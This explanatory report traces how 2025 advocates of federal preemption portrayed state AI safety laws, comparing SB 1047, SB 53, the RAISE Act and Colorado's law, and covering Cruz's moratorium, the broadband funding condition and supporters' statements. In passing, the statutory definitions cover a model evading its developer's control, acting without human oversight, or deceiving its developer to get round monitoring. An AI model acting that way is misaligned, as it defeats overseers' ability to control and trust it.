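# How advocates of federal preemption portrayed state AI safety laws in 2025

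## The state laws, the moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House twice tried to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, usually called the moratorium, to the federal budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate commerce committee, led work on the measure in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. On 11 December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

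Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the states had filled the gap with laws on many subjects, including faked images of political candidates, software that sets rents, and automated decisions about jobs and housing. A few measures addressed the risk that one of the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier models") could contribute to mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. These catastrophic-risk laws are chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Much of the argument in 2025 was about state AI laws in general, so it is not obvious how far it was aimed at the catastrophic-risk laws.

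Cruz and the White House wanted federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Only Congress, or an agency using a power that Congress gave it, can preempt state law, so a president cannot do it just by signing an order. Preemption ordinarily replaces a state rule with a federal one. Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that a moratorium suspends the state's power for a time and need not put anything in its place. The 2025 moratorium did not include a federal rule to replace the state laws.

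Opponents of state AI laws made three charges against them. The patchwork charge is that differing state laws burden AI companies and slow innovation. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, gave Fortune (2025) the standard version when he said, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Someone can hold this view and still think each state's law is sensible. The speculative-harm charge is that a law addresses a danger nobody has shown to be real. The doomer charge is that a law comes from people who exaggerate AI's dangers, either because they sincerely expect disaster or because they gain from the fear of it. On their face, the speculative-harm and doomer charges apply much better to a law on catastrophic risk than to one on faked images, which plainly exist, while the patchwork charge can apply to a law on any subject.

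### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The relevant state measures are California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; California's SB 53, a narrower law that he signed a year later; and New York's RAISE Act. All three identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The RAISE Act changed so much between the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and the version due to take effect on 1 January 2027 that there are four texts to compare.

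| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer with the full duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Annual revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million |
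| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | Over $1 billion | At least $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| Bars release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protects whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
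| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of these measures. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, developers would have had to meet several requirements before training a covered model. They would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly and completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Before release, they would have had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training,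 evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Companies that operate large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill gave no figure for "mass casualties". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), he did so over concerns that the bill could stifle innovation.

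SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no safety standard of its own. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which is true but understates the difference. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and then comply with it. The state can fine a company for breaking its own published rules, for failing to publish or report, or for making materially false statements about the risk, but not for releasing a model that regulators think is too dangerous.

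The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has several parts, and a case must meet all of them. The risk has to be foreseeable and material. The developer's frontier model has to contribute materially to the deaths, injuries or property damage, which must arise from a single incident. And the model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
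- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

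Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a small company that trained a frontier model would have to publish and report but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

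The reporting duty is also narrow. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require that somebody has already been hurt, whether through stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control over a model, or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

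The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, when they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

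SB 53 itself preempts any rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city or county adopted on or after 1 January 2025. Cruz wanted Congress to preempt state laws in a similar way, except that SB 53 put a state law in place of the local rules. The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's.

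New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. The bill that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to write and publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test records and put safeguards in place. It also included a rule that a developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime. Reportable incidents included the theft of model weights or a critical failure of technical controls, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill also covered some smaller models made by "distillation", training a small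 model on the output of a large one, where the computing cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 but did not want it to take effect as written. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She and the legislature had therefore agreed on changes before she signed it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the statute signed in December still had the old thresholds based on computing cost. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

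The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, made the promised changes. It replaces all of the RAISE Act's original text with wording that closely follows SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. It drops the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with the provisions on near misses and distilled models. The amended law also has some provisions that California's lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay towards its costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York still has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections.

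Critics who attacked the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025 were responding to a version with a deployment ban and fines of up to $30 million, neither of which is in the law that takes effect in 2027.

### The Colorado AI Act

The state law that drew the most attention in these debates, the Colorado AI Act, was of a different kind. The legislature passed it in 2024 to govern the use of AI in important decisions about people's access to jobs, health care, education and housing. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it has been at the centre of state and federal discussion ever since. The Act required developers of "high-risk" systems and businesses that deploy them to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. It also required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox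 Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

The Colorado act's coverage doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. A simple program for sorting job applications could fall under the act, while a frontier model that nobody used for such decisions might not. The act addresses harm to individual applicants and tenants. Arguments against either the act or SB 53 have little bearing on the other.

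The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Its start date moved from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that focuses on transparency and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### The House and Senate versions of the moratorium

The House version applied to every state directly. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the measure, reprints the text that passed the House in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The text would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but there would have been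 little point without a way to enforce them.

The House exempted from the moratorium any provision that carries a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits, procurement and the like. To qualify, such a law could not impose requirements on design, performance, documentation or civil liability unless federal law also imposed them or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

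SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have failed these tests. Both regulate AI models, which the moratorium defined in almost the same words as the RAISE Act as passed. Both impose documentation requirements, which the exemption specifically ruled out, and both rely on civil penalties, so the exemption for criminal laws would not have applied. A lawyer for California might have argued that a model used only inside its developer's offices had not "entered into interstate commerce", or that a rule against firing whistleblowers regulates employers rather than models. But the core duties to publish a framework and report incidents appear to be clearly covered by the moratorium.

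The House version could not survive in the Senate as written because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority when most legislation needs 60 votes. The Byrd rule restricts provisions in such a bill that are not really about the budget. Any senator can object to one, and the presiding officer rules on the advice of the Senate's parliamentarian. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. A ban on enforcing state laws does not by itself spend or raise money, so Cruz needed to attach it to something that does.

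Cruz's Senate version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for building internet connections, and made a ten-year pause in enforcing AI laws a condition of the money. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, reports that the parliamentarian found this proposal compatible with the Byrd rule. In Alvarez's slightly different account, Cruz's first text mentioned BEAD only in passing and would have bound every state regardless of the funding, and Cruz tied the pause more firmly to the funding after the parliamentarian raised concerns. The Senate version also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez says the moratorium might therefore have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

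Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new $500 million, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, read the text as covering the entire fund. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she wrote that the federal agency running BEAD had already committed money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. She argued that the new text barred states from doing so until they certified that they would comply with the pause, and that it let the agency take back committed money and reissue it with the AI condition attached. On this reading, Utah could have lost access to $317 million even if it had not asked for a share of the new funds. Cantwell opposed the pause, but she based her analysis on specific subsections, and Alvarez, another critic, also thought the full programme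 was probably at risk.

That dispute determines what a state could have lost by keeping a catastrophic-risk law. If Cruz was right, California could have turned down its share of $500 million and enforced SB 53, but if Cantwell was right, keeping the law would have put the state's whole broadband allocation at risk. Under either reading, the pause would have covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act in a state that accepted the terms, because the Senate version used the same broad language about limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating AI.

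In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. Blackburn's stated worries were children's safety online, consumer privacy and the exploitation of creators, not catastrophic risk. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell and others in the amendment that removed the moratorium.

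A list of the state laws at risk gives some sense of what people thought the dispute was about. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists more than a dozen examples, including the Colorado AI Act, California's rules on disclosing training data, bans on rent-setting algorithms, civil remedies for people depicted in sexual deepfakes, and a Tennessee law against imitating a person's voice. It includes no catastrophic-risk law, but this is weak evidence about what the moratorium's backers wanted, because Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had good reason to choose laws that voters would miss. The summary also mostly covered laws already enacted, and no state had enacted a catastrophic-risk law at the time.

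### What was in force, and when

When the Senate voted on 1 July 2025, no major catastrophic-risk law was in force. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 nine months earlier. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but Hochul had not signed it. California legislators were still rewriting SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have required outside audits from 2030. The final act lowered the threshold to 50 and dropped the audits.

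So the moratorium could only have stopped catastrophic-risk laws from taking effect later, since none was in force that summer. We can't infer from this what its supporters intended, because a ten-year ban is at least as much about future laws as existing ones, and anyone following the California or New York legislature could see such laws coming.

When Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, SB 53 had been enacted but would not take effect until 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act had gone to Hochul for signature two days earlier. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers later judged that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

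The main dates in 2025 run as follows.

- 11 May: Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee publish the first text of the moratorium, as IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reports.
- 14 May: the committee approves it, 29–24, in a party-line vote recorded by the National Law Review.
- 22 May: the House passes the budget bill, 215–214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* notes that the exemption for criminal penalties was a late addition.
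- 5 June: the Senate version appears, with the condition on BEAD money.
- 12 June: both houses of New York's legislature pass the RAISE Act.
- 1 July: the Senate strikes out the moratorium.
- 4 July: Trump signs the budget bill without it.
- 5 September: the California Assembly makes the amendments that turn SB 53 into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, according to the California Legislature.
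- 29 September: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 17–18 November: news breaks that House Republican leaders are considering preemption again, this time in the annual defence bill, and Trump attacks state overregulation on social media.
- 19 November: a draft of the executive order leaks.
- 9 December: the RAISE Act goes to Hochul, almost six months after its passage, according to the bill history at Plural Policy (2025).
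- 11 December: Trump signs the executive order.
- 19 December: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.

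## Ted Cruz and the coalition for the moratorium

Cruz dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe almost a year before the Senate voted on the moratorium, but he was then arguing against federal legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills on 31 July 2024, including the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). Democrats held the Senate, and Cruz was the committee's senior Republican. In his opening statement, which the committee published as *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he argued that "these existential dangers are all theoretical", since nobody had seen AI do such damage. He added that the exaggeration behind broad AI regulation would make the science-fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov laugh.

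Cruz then described how he thought alarm about AI turns into law. In his account, wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies hype their inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous, and ask the government to save them from themselves. Their companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write the frameworks and bills. The companies then applaud the new bureaucracy, which he said protects them from smaller competitors and makes work for consultants while innovation moves to China. Cruz called this regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

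This combines the speculative-harm charge with the self-interest version of the doomer charge, but one can be right without the other. A danger can be real even if the companies warning about it would profit from regulation. The only reason Cruz gave for thinking the danger was small was that it had not happened yet.

He accepted that some AI risks already deserved a law, and mentioned cybersecurity vulnerabilities and sexual deepfakes. He called his own bill on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, a "tailored solution to a real problem". According to Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, he also opposed a bill by a fellow Republican, John Thune, now the majority leader, that would have had a federal standards agency monitor dangerous AI activity. Cruz did not mention SB 1047 in the statement, though it was before the California legislature that summer.

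### Cruz's argument in 2025

By May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate and Cruz chaired its Commerce Committee. On 8 May, three days before House Republicans published the first text of the moratorium, he opened a hearing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and three other technology executives. The committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), contains the fullest version of his case, which starts from a comparison with the early internet.

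Cruz said that in the 1990s Congress and President Bill Clinton deliberately regulated the internet with a light touch. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he described as deregulation, and a 1998 law that limited state taxes on the internet. By 2000, he said, the country had seen five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment growth, and hundreds of thousands of new jobs. This argument appeals partly because the harm from early rules is hard to see. When a rule discourages someone from founding a company, nobody can count the products the company would have made.

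The 1998 law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, was also a model for the moratorium. Cruz described it as a ten-year moratorium, but it originally ran for three years, and Congress kept renewing it before making it permanent. In *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, a piece for the advocacy group Digital Liberty, Erwin saw the same path for AI and remarked that the tax ban became permanent "once everyone was used to it". The act is a precedent for Congress holding back the states while a technology is young, without first writing a full federal code. But it covered only taxes on internet access and taxes that treated online commerce unfairly. States could still pass safety or consumer protection laws for online businesses, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing most laws aimed at AI.

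Cruz used Europe as a warning against regulating AI. He said that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993, that the American economy was now more than 50 percent larger, and that technology and shale oil and gas accounted for nearly all of the difference. By his own account, then, part of the gap was unrelated to Europe's regulation of the internet. His figure on start-ups is more relevant. Citing a European Commission report, he said that EU companies receive only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of what American companies receive, and that, according to the report, European regulation is to blame. Cruz argued that President Biden's executive order on AI had brought the European approach to the United States by casting AI as "dangerous and opaque", and that the order had inspired similar efforts in state legislatures.

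The race with China made the argument urgent. In remarks that autumn, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz said that the winner's values would be built into AI, and that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool for surveillance and control. A state law binds companies that do business in that state and does little to slow developers in China. If the U.S. lead matters as much as Cruz thinks, even a sensible safety rule does some harm by slowing American companies, and its supporters need to show that the benefits are greater.

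He also worried about start-ups. A company has to pay lawyers to work out what each state requires whether it has ten employees or ten thousand, so the cost is hardest on the smallest companies. This objection applies better to the Colorado AI Act, which covered businesses that use AI for important decisions, than to SB 53, which reserves its main duties for large developers.

Cruz had fewer proposals for what should replace the state laws. At the May hearing, Cantwell said that the committee had passed seven AI bills in 2024, and that she thought they stalled at the end of the year because Cruz was not ready to negotiate. Cruz had spoken against federal AI rules in July 2024 and was now preparing to stop the states from enforcing theirs. These positions are consistent with his comparison of AI to the internet, which implies that the best early policy is to have few rules at any level of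 government. They are harder to reconcile with his later call for a single federal standard.

### The state laws Cruz named

At the May hearing, Cruz complained of "needless state overregulation" and heavy compliance costs, which is close to the argument that state laws create a patchwork. He also mocked proposals to test AI for discrimination, but he did not name any state law.

Cruz was more specific in an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation on 28 June, three days before the Senate vote. He said California had passed AI legislation that would have crippled American AI and was "so left-wing" that even Newsom refused to sign it. Cruz did not name the bill, but the description fits SB 1047. He also said that Colorado's law "turns AI into the left's DEI police", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion policies. He warned that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium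 would be giving a "massive gift to communist China".

When Cruz did discuss a catastrophic-risk bill, he attacked it as left-wing and ruinous. He did not repeat his 2024 claim that the danger was theoretical, although it would have been an obvious argument against SB 1047.

In the same interview, Cruz tried to reassure Republicans who wanted to keep their own states' laws. He said the moratorium would not affect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, because the moratorium exempted laws of general applicability. Even if he was right about Tennessee, that exemption would have done little to protect frontier AI laws in California or New York, because those laws apply specifically to AI developers.

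On 10 September, Cruz released a framework for federal AI legislation at a subcommittee hearing. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), it had five aims:

- promoting innovation and speeding up permits for AI infrastructure;
- protecting free speech;
- preventing a "patchwork of burdensome AI regulation";
- stopping harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and scams;
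- defending human dignity, including through bioethics.

Catastrophic risk is not among them. The only part Cruz had turned into a bill was the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal regulations that got in the way of their AI products. In return, they would have to take responsibility for mitigating risks to health and consumers.

Cruz asked the witness, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, why state AI laws, "such as those in California and Colorado", threatened innovation, and whether the administration supported preempting them. "A patchwork of State regulations is anti-innovation," Kratsios replied. He argued that it gives large technology companies more power because they have "armies of lawyers" to deal with each state's rules. He said the administration was looking closely at preemption and wanted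 to work on it with Congress.

Cruz then described only Colorado's law. He said it required big technology companies to report users whose actions could create a "disparate impact", a legal term for a policy that harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. Cruz called this "a radical liberal theory". Kratsios agreed that the law was a very good example of why preemption was needed. Neither described a California law, although the California Assembly had amended SB 53 into its final form five days earlier.

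When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, later asked Kratsios about biosecurity, he called it important and said that several federal agencies had built the capacity to test language models for such issues. Biological weapons are one of the main risks that SB 53 addresses. At least on this risk, though, the president's science adviser treated testing AI models as a normal job for government.

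Cruz repeated his case at a summit held by the news outlet Politico on 16 September. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, he called for "one clear federal standard" and said that contradictory rules from every state and city would guarantee failure. He described himself as a "ferocious believer in federalism and states' rights", but argued that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce. He again criticised Colorado's law in detail, saying it required audits to make sure that AI systems met diversity goals. He also told the summit that the moratorium was "not at all dead" (Whitford, 2025, *State AI law moratorium proposal ‘not at all dead’*).

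Cruz also asked whether the audience wanted "Karen Bass and comrade Mamdani" setting the rules for AI, according to *control over tech* (2025), a repost of a news story about the event. Neither Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, nor Zohran Mamdani, then the Democratic candidate for mayor of New York City, wrote SB 53 or the RAISE Act. According to the same story, California lawmakers had just passed a bill on transparency by AI developers, so Newsom had not yet signed SB 53 when Cruz spoke.

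Cruz's remark about California and New York is a different complaint from the patchwork charge. A patchwork is a problem because the rules differ. Cruz also objected that one or two large states could set a single rule for everybody, since a company might find it easier to follow California's law nationwide than to run a separate version of its business there. According to Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025), White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan made the same point at the summit, saying that the federal government did not want California setting AI rules for the country. This second complaint fits SB 53 better because it can apply even if only one state has such a law.

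Governor Newsom's office answered Cruz two days later in *Californication of AI?* (2025). It defended existing laws on sexual deepfakes, watermarks, performers' digital likenesses, AI robocalls and deceptive election content. Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, so his office could not list it as a law, but the exchange still left catastrophic risk out of the public argument.

Punchbowl News' *Cruz says California AI laws should spur preemption* reports that California's new technology laws were motivating Cruz to try preemption again, though he acknowledged that it would be difficult. This is the closest he came to responding to SB 53 in these 2025 statements, but he was referring to the new laws generally, which also included rules on chatbots, pricing and employment. He did not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act in any of the statements.

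### The killer-robot advertisement

In June 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit that opposed the moratorium, was planning an advertising campaign about conservatives' past alarm over AI. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* reports that the campaign would highlight warnings from politicians, including Cruz, about AI gaining superhuman abilities and "going rogue".

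The advertisement that appeared on 30 June, the day before the Senate vote, had weaker material. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes its clip from Cruz's podcast, in which Cruz asks Elon Musk, "What are the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity?" and Musk answers that it is 20 percent likely. The warning comes from Musk, since Cruz only asks a question.

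Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." He was joking, but the joke works even if the danger is real. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance, told the Houston Chronicle that Cruz sees no perfect choice but thinks the United States must beat China. According to Steinhauser, a catastrophe would be just as bad whichever country caused it. Steinhauser opposed the moratorium, so his summary deserves some caution, though it fits Cruz's remark on the podcast.

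This is a more serious argument than the one from 2024, because someone can accept that AI might cause a disaster and still reject state safety laws. It depends on the claims that those laws would slow American companies enough to matter and that an American lead would make the world safer than a slower race would. If an American system could cause the same catastrophe as a Chinese one, winning the race would not remove that danger.

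### Eleven statements of support

In June 2025, after the parliamentarian again approved the Senate version, the Senate Commerce Committee published *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. It contains statements from ten organisations or groups of organisations and one individual.

| Supporter | Says "patchwork" | Mentions harm to start-ups or small firms | States named | Main argument |
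|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Yes | Yes | None | State rules shut out start-ups and hold the US back against China |
| Americans for Prosperity | Yes | Yes | None | State laws would "strangle innovation" |
| Americans for Tax Reform | No | No | None | The measure fits the budget rules and comes with sales of radio spectrum |
| Club for Growth | No | No | California, Colorado | States should not "regulate AI to death" |
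| Consumer Technology Association | No | No | None | Congress needs room to write a national framework |
| Information Technology Industry Council | No | No | None | AI needs federal investment and predictable national rules |
| National Association of Manufacturers | Yes | No | None | Fifty sets of rules could stifle innovation |
| National Retail Federation | No | No | None | A pause would let Congress set national standards |
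| Technology Councils of North America | Yes | Yes | None | Conflicting rules raise costs and deter investment |
| US and local Chambers of Commerce | Yes | Yes | None | Small businesses cannot keep up with conflicting rules |
| Will Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute | No | No | None | Getting regulation right matters more than speed |

Five of the eleven statements use the word "patchwork", and several others make a similar point by asking for national rules. Only the Club for Growth names any states, and it does not say which of their laws it objects to. None of the statements mentions catastrophic risk. None calls a harm speculative or exaggerated, though Rinehart comes closest by asking for "evidence-based" regulation. The committee promised in its introduction that the pause would spare laws on people's likenesses, consumer protection, privacy and children's safety, but it made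 no such promise about laws on the most dangerous models.

The committee chose these statements and cut several of them short, so they show what Cruz's staff expected to persuade senators and may not reflect everything the groups believed. The groups also had reason to favour the patchwork charge, because people who want Congress to take over a subject have to explain why the states should stay out of it. The speculative-harm charge gives no reason to prefer federal rules to state ones, since Congress should not regulate an imaginary harm either.

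The Texas Tribune reported that the American Innovators Network also contacted Senate offices and organised emails, calls and texts. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, another group close to the technology industry, said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China. But the Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, opposed Cruz's measure as a "federal AI power grab".

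### What the groups wrote about the catastrophic-risk bills

Some of the same organisations were much more willing to call the danger hypothetical when they wrote about a particular catastrophic-risk bill. In August 2024, eight groups, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the groups called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical" and wrote that nobody had yet misused an AI model to cause mass casualties, but they called the damage to California's economy "all too real". They were applying to a state catastrophic-risk bill the same charge that Cruz had made in Washington four weeks earlier.

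To support it, the groups cited academic research which found that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and therefore pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, it concerns models becoming dangerous on their own and leaves open whether a model could help a person make a biological weapon, which falls under the definition of critical harm that the groups quoted. The economic damage was also a prediction, because the bill had not taken effect.

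Their more fundamental objection was that a law should punish people who misuse AI, not regulate the development of models. In their view, SB 1047 was the wrong kind of law no matter how large the risk was, because a developer cannot control everything its users do.

The American Innovators Network argued against the RAISE Act in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, warning that "premature regulation based on hypothetical harms" could block useful work in health care, education and climate research. Its statement for Cruz's committee was instead about the patchwork of state laws and the race with China.

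The group also claimed that the bill would eventually cover every start-up, because the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life. That exaggerates the bill's reach, since the threshold counted only the cost of computing for frontier models, which most start-ups never train. The group had a stronger case when it objected to the bill's coverage of cheap distilled models.

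The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, wrote to Hochul that the RAISE Act "lacks a clear policy rationale" and offers the public no concrete benefit, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. That comes close to the charge that the harms are speculative, since a law against a nonexistent danger would have no benefit.

Other critics of SB 1047 did not argue about whether the danger was real. Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, and Adam Thierer of R Street signed a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). They objected that an early version of the bill would require developers to guarantee, even before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. They also expected it to phase out the most capable open-source models, which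 anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot supervise a model after releasing it. Safety researchers use such models, so the bill might have hindered the safety work it was meant to encourage. The signatories said they shared the goal of responsible development.

By the end of August, lawmakers had amended the bill to require developers to take "reasonable care". The change partly addressed the complaint about guarantees but did little for open-source developers, who would still have had to judge how strangers might misuse a model.

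Business groups mostly objected to cost and timing. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Ten months later, after Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, the Chamber supported a moratorium that contained no federal rule. The Consumer Technology Association and the Software & Information Industry Association, in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), described the bill as well intentioned but harmful to innovation, California's economy and national security.

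NetChoice changed its emphasis between the two bills. In NetChoice's letter against the RAISE Act, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) praised the bill's "noble intentions" and did not call the danger theoretical. He first objected that the bill would add to a "harmful patchwork" of state rules on a national issue. He also argued that requiring companies to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm would compel speech and so violate the First Amendment. He relied on a case in which NetChoice had persuaded a federal appeals court that California could not make websites give opinions about the potential harms of their own designs. That argument could also apply to SB 53, because its main requirement is publication.

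Hedger compared the RAISE Act to holding a carmaker responsible when a driver speeds. The comparison is loose, since the bill fined developers for their own failures, such as not keeping test records or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But a developer would have had to foresee misuse to judge that risk, and Hedger had a point that "unreasonable risk" is hard to define for a technology with so many uses. Hochul later made a similar complaint about the bill.

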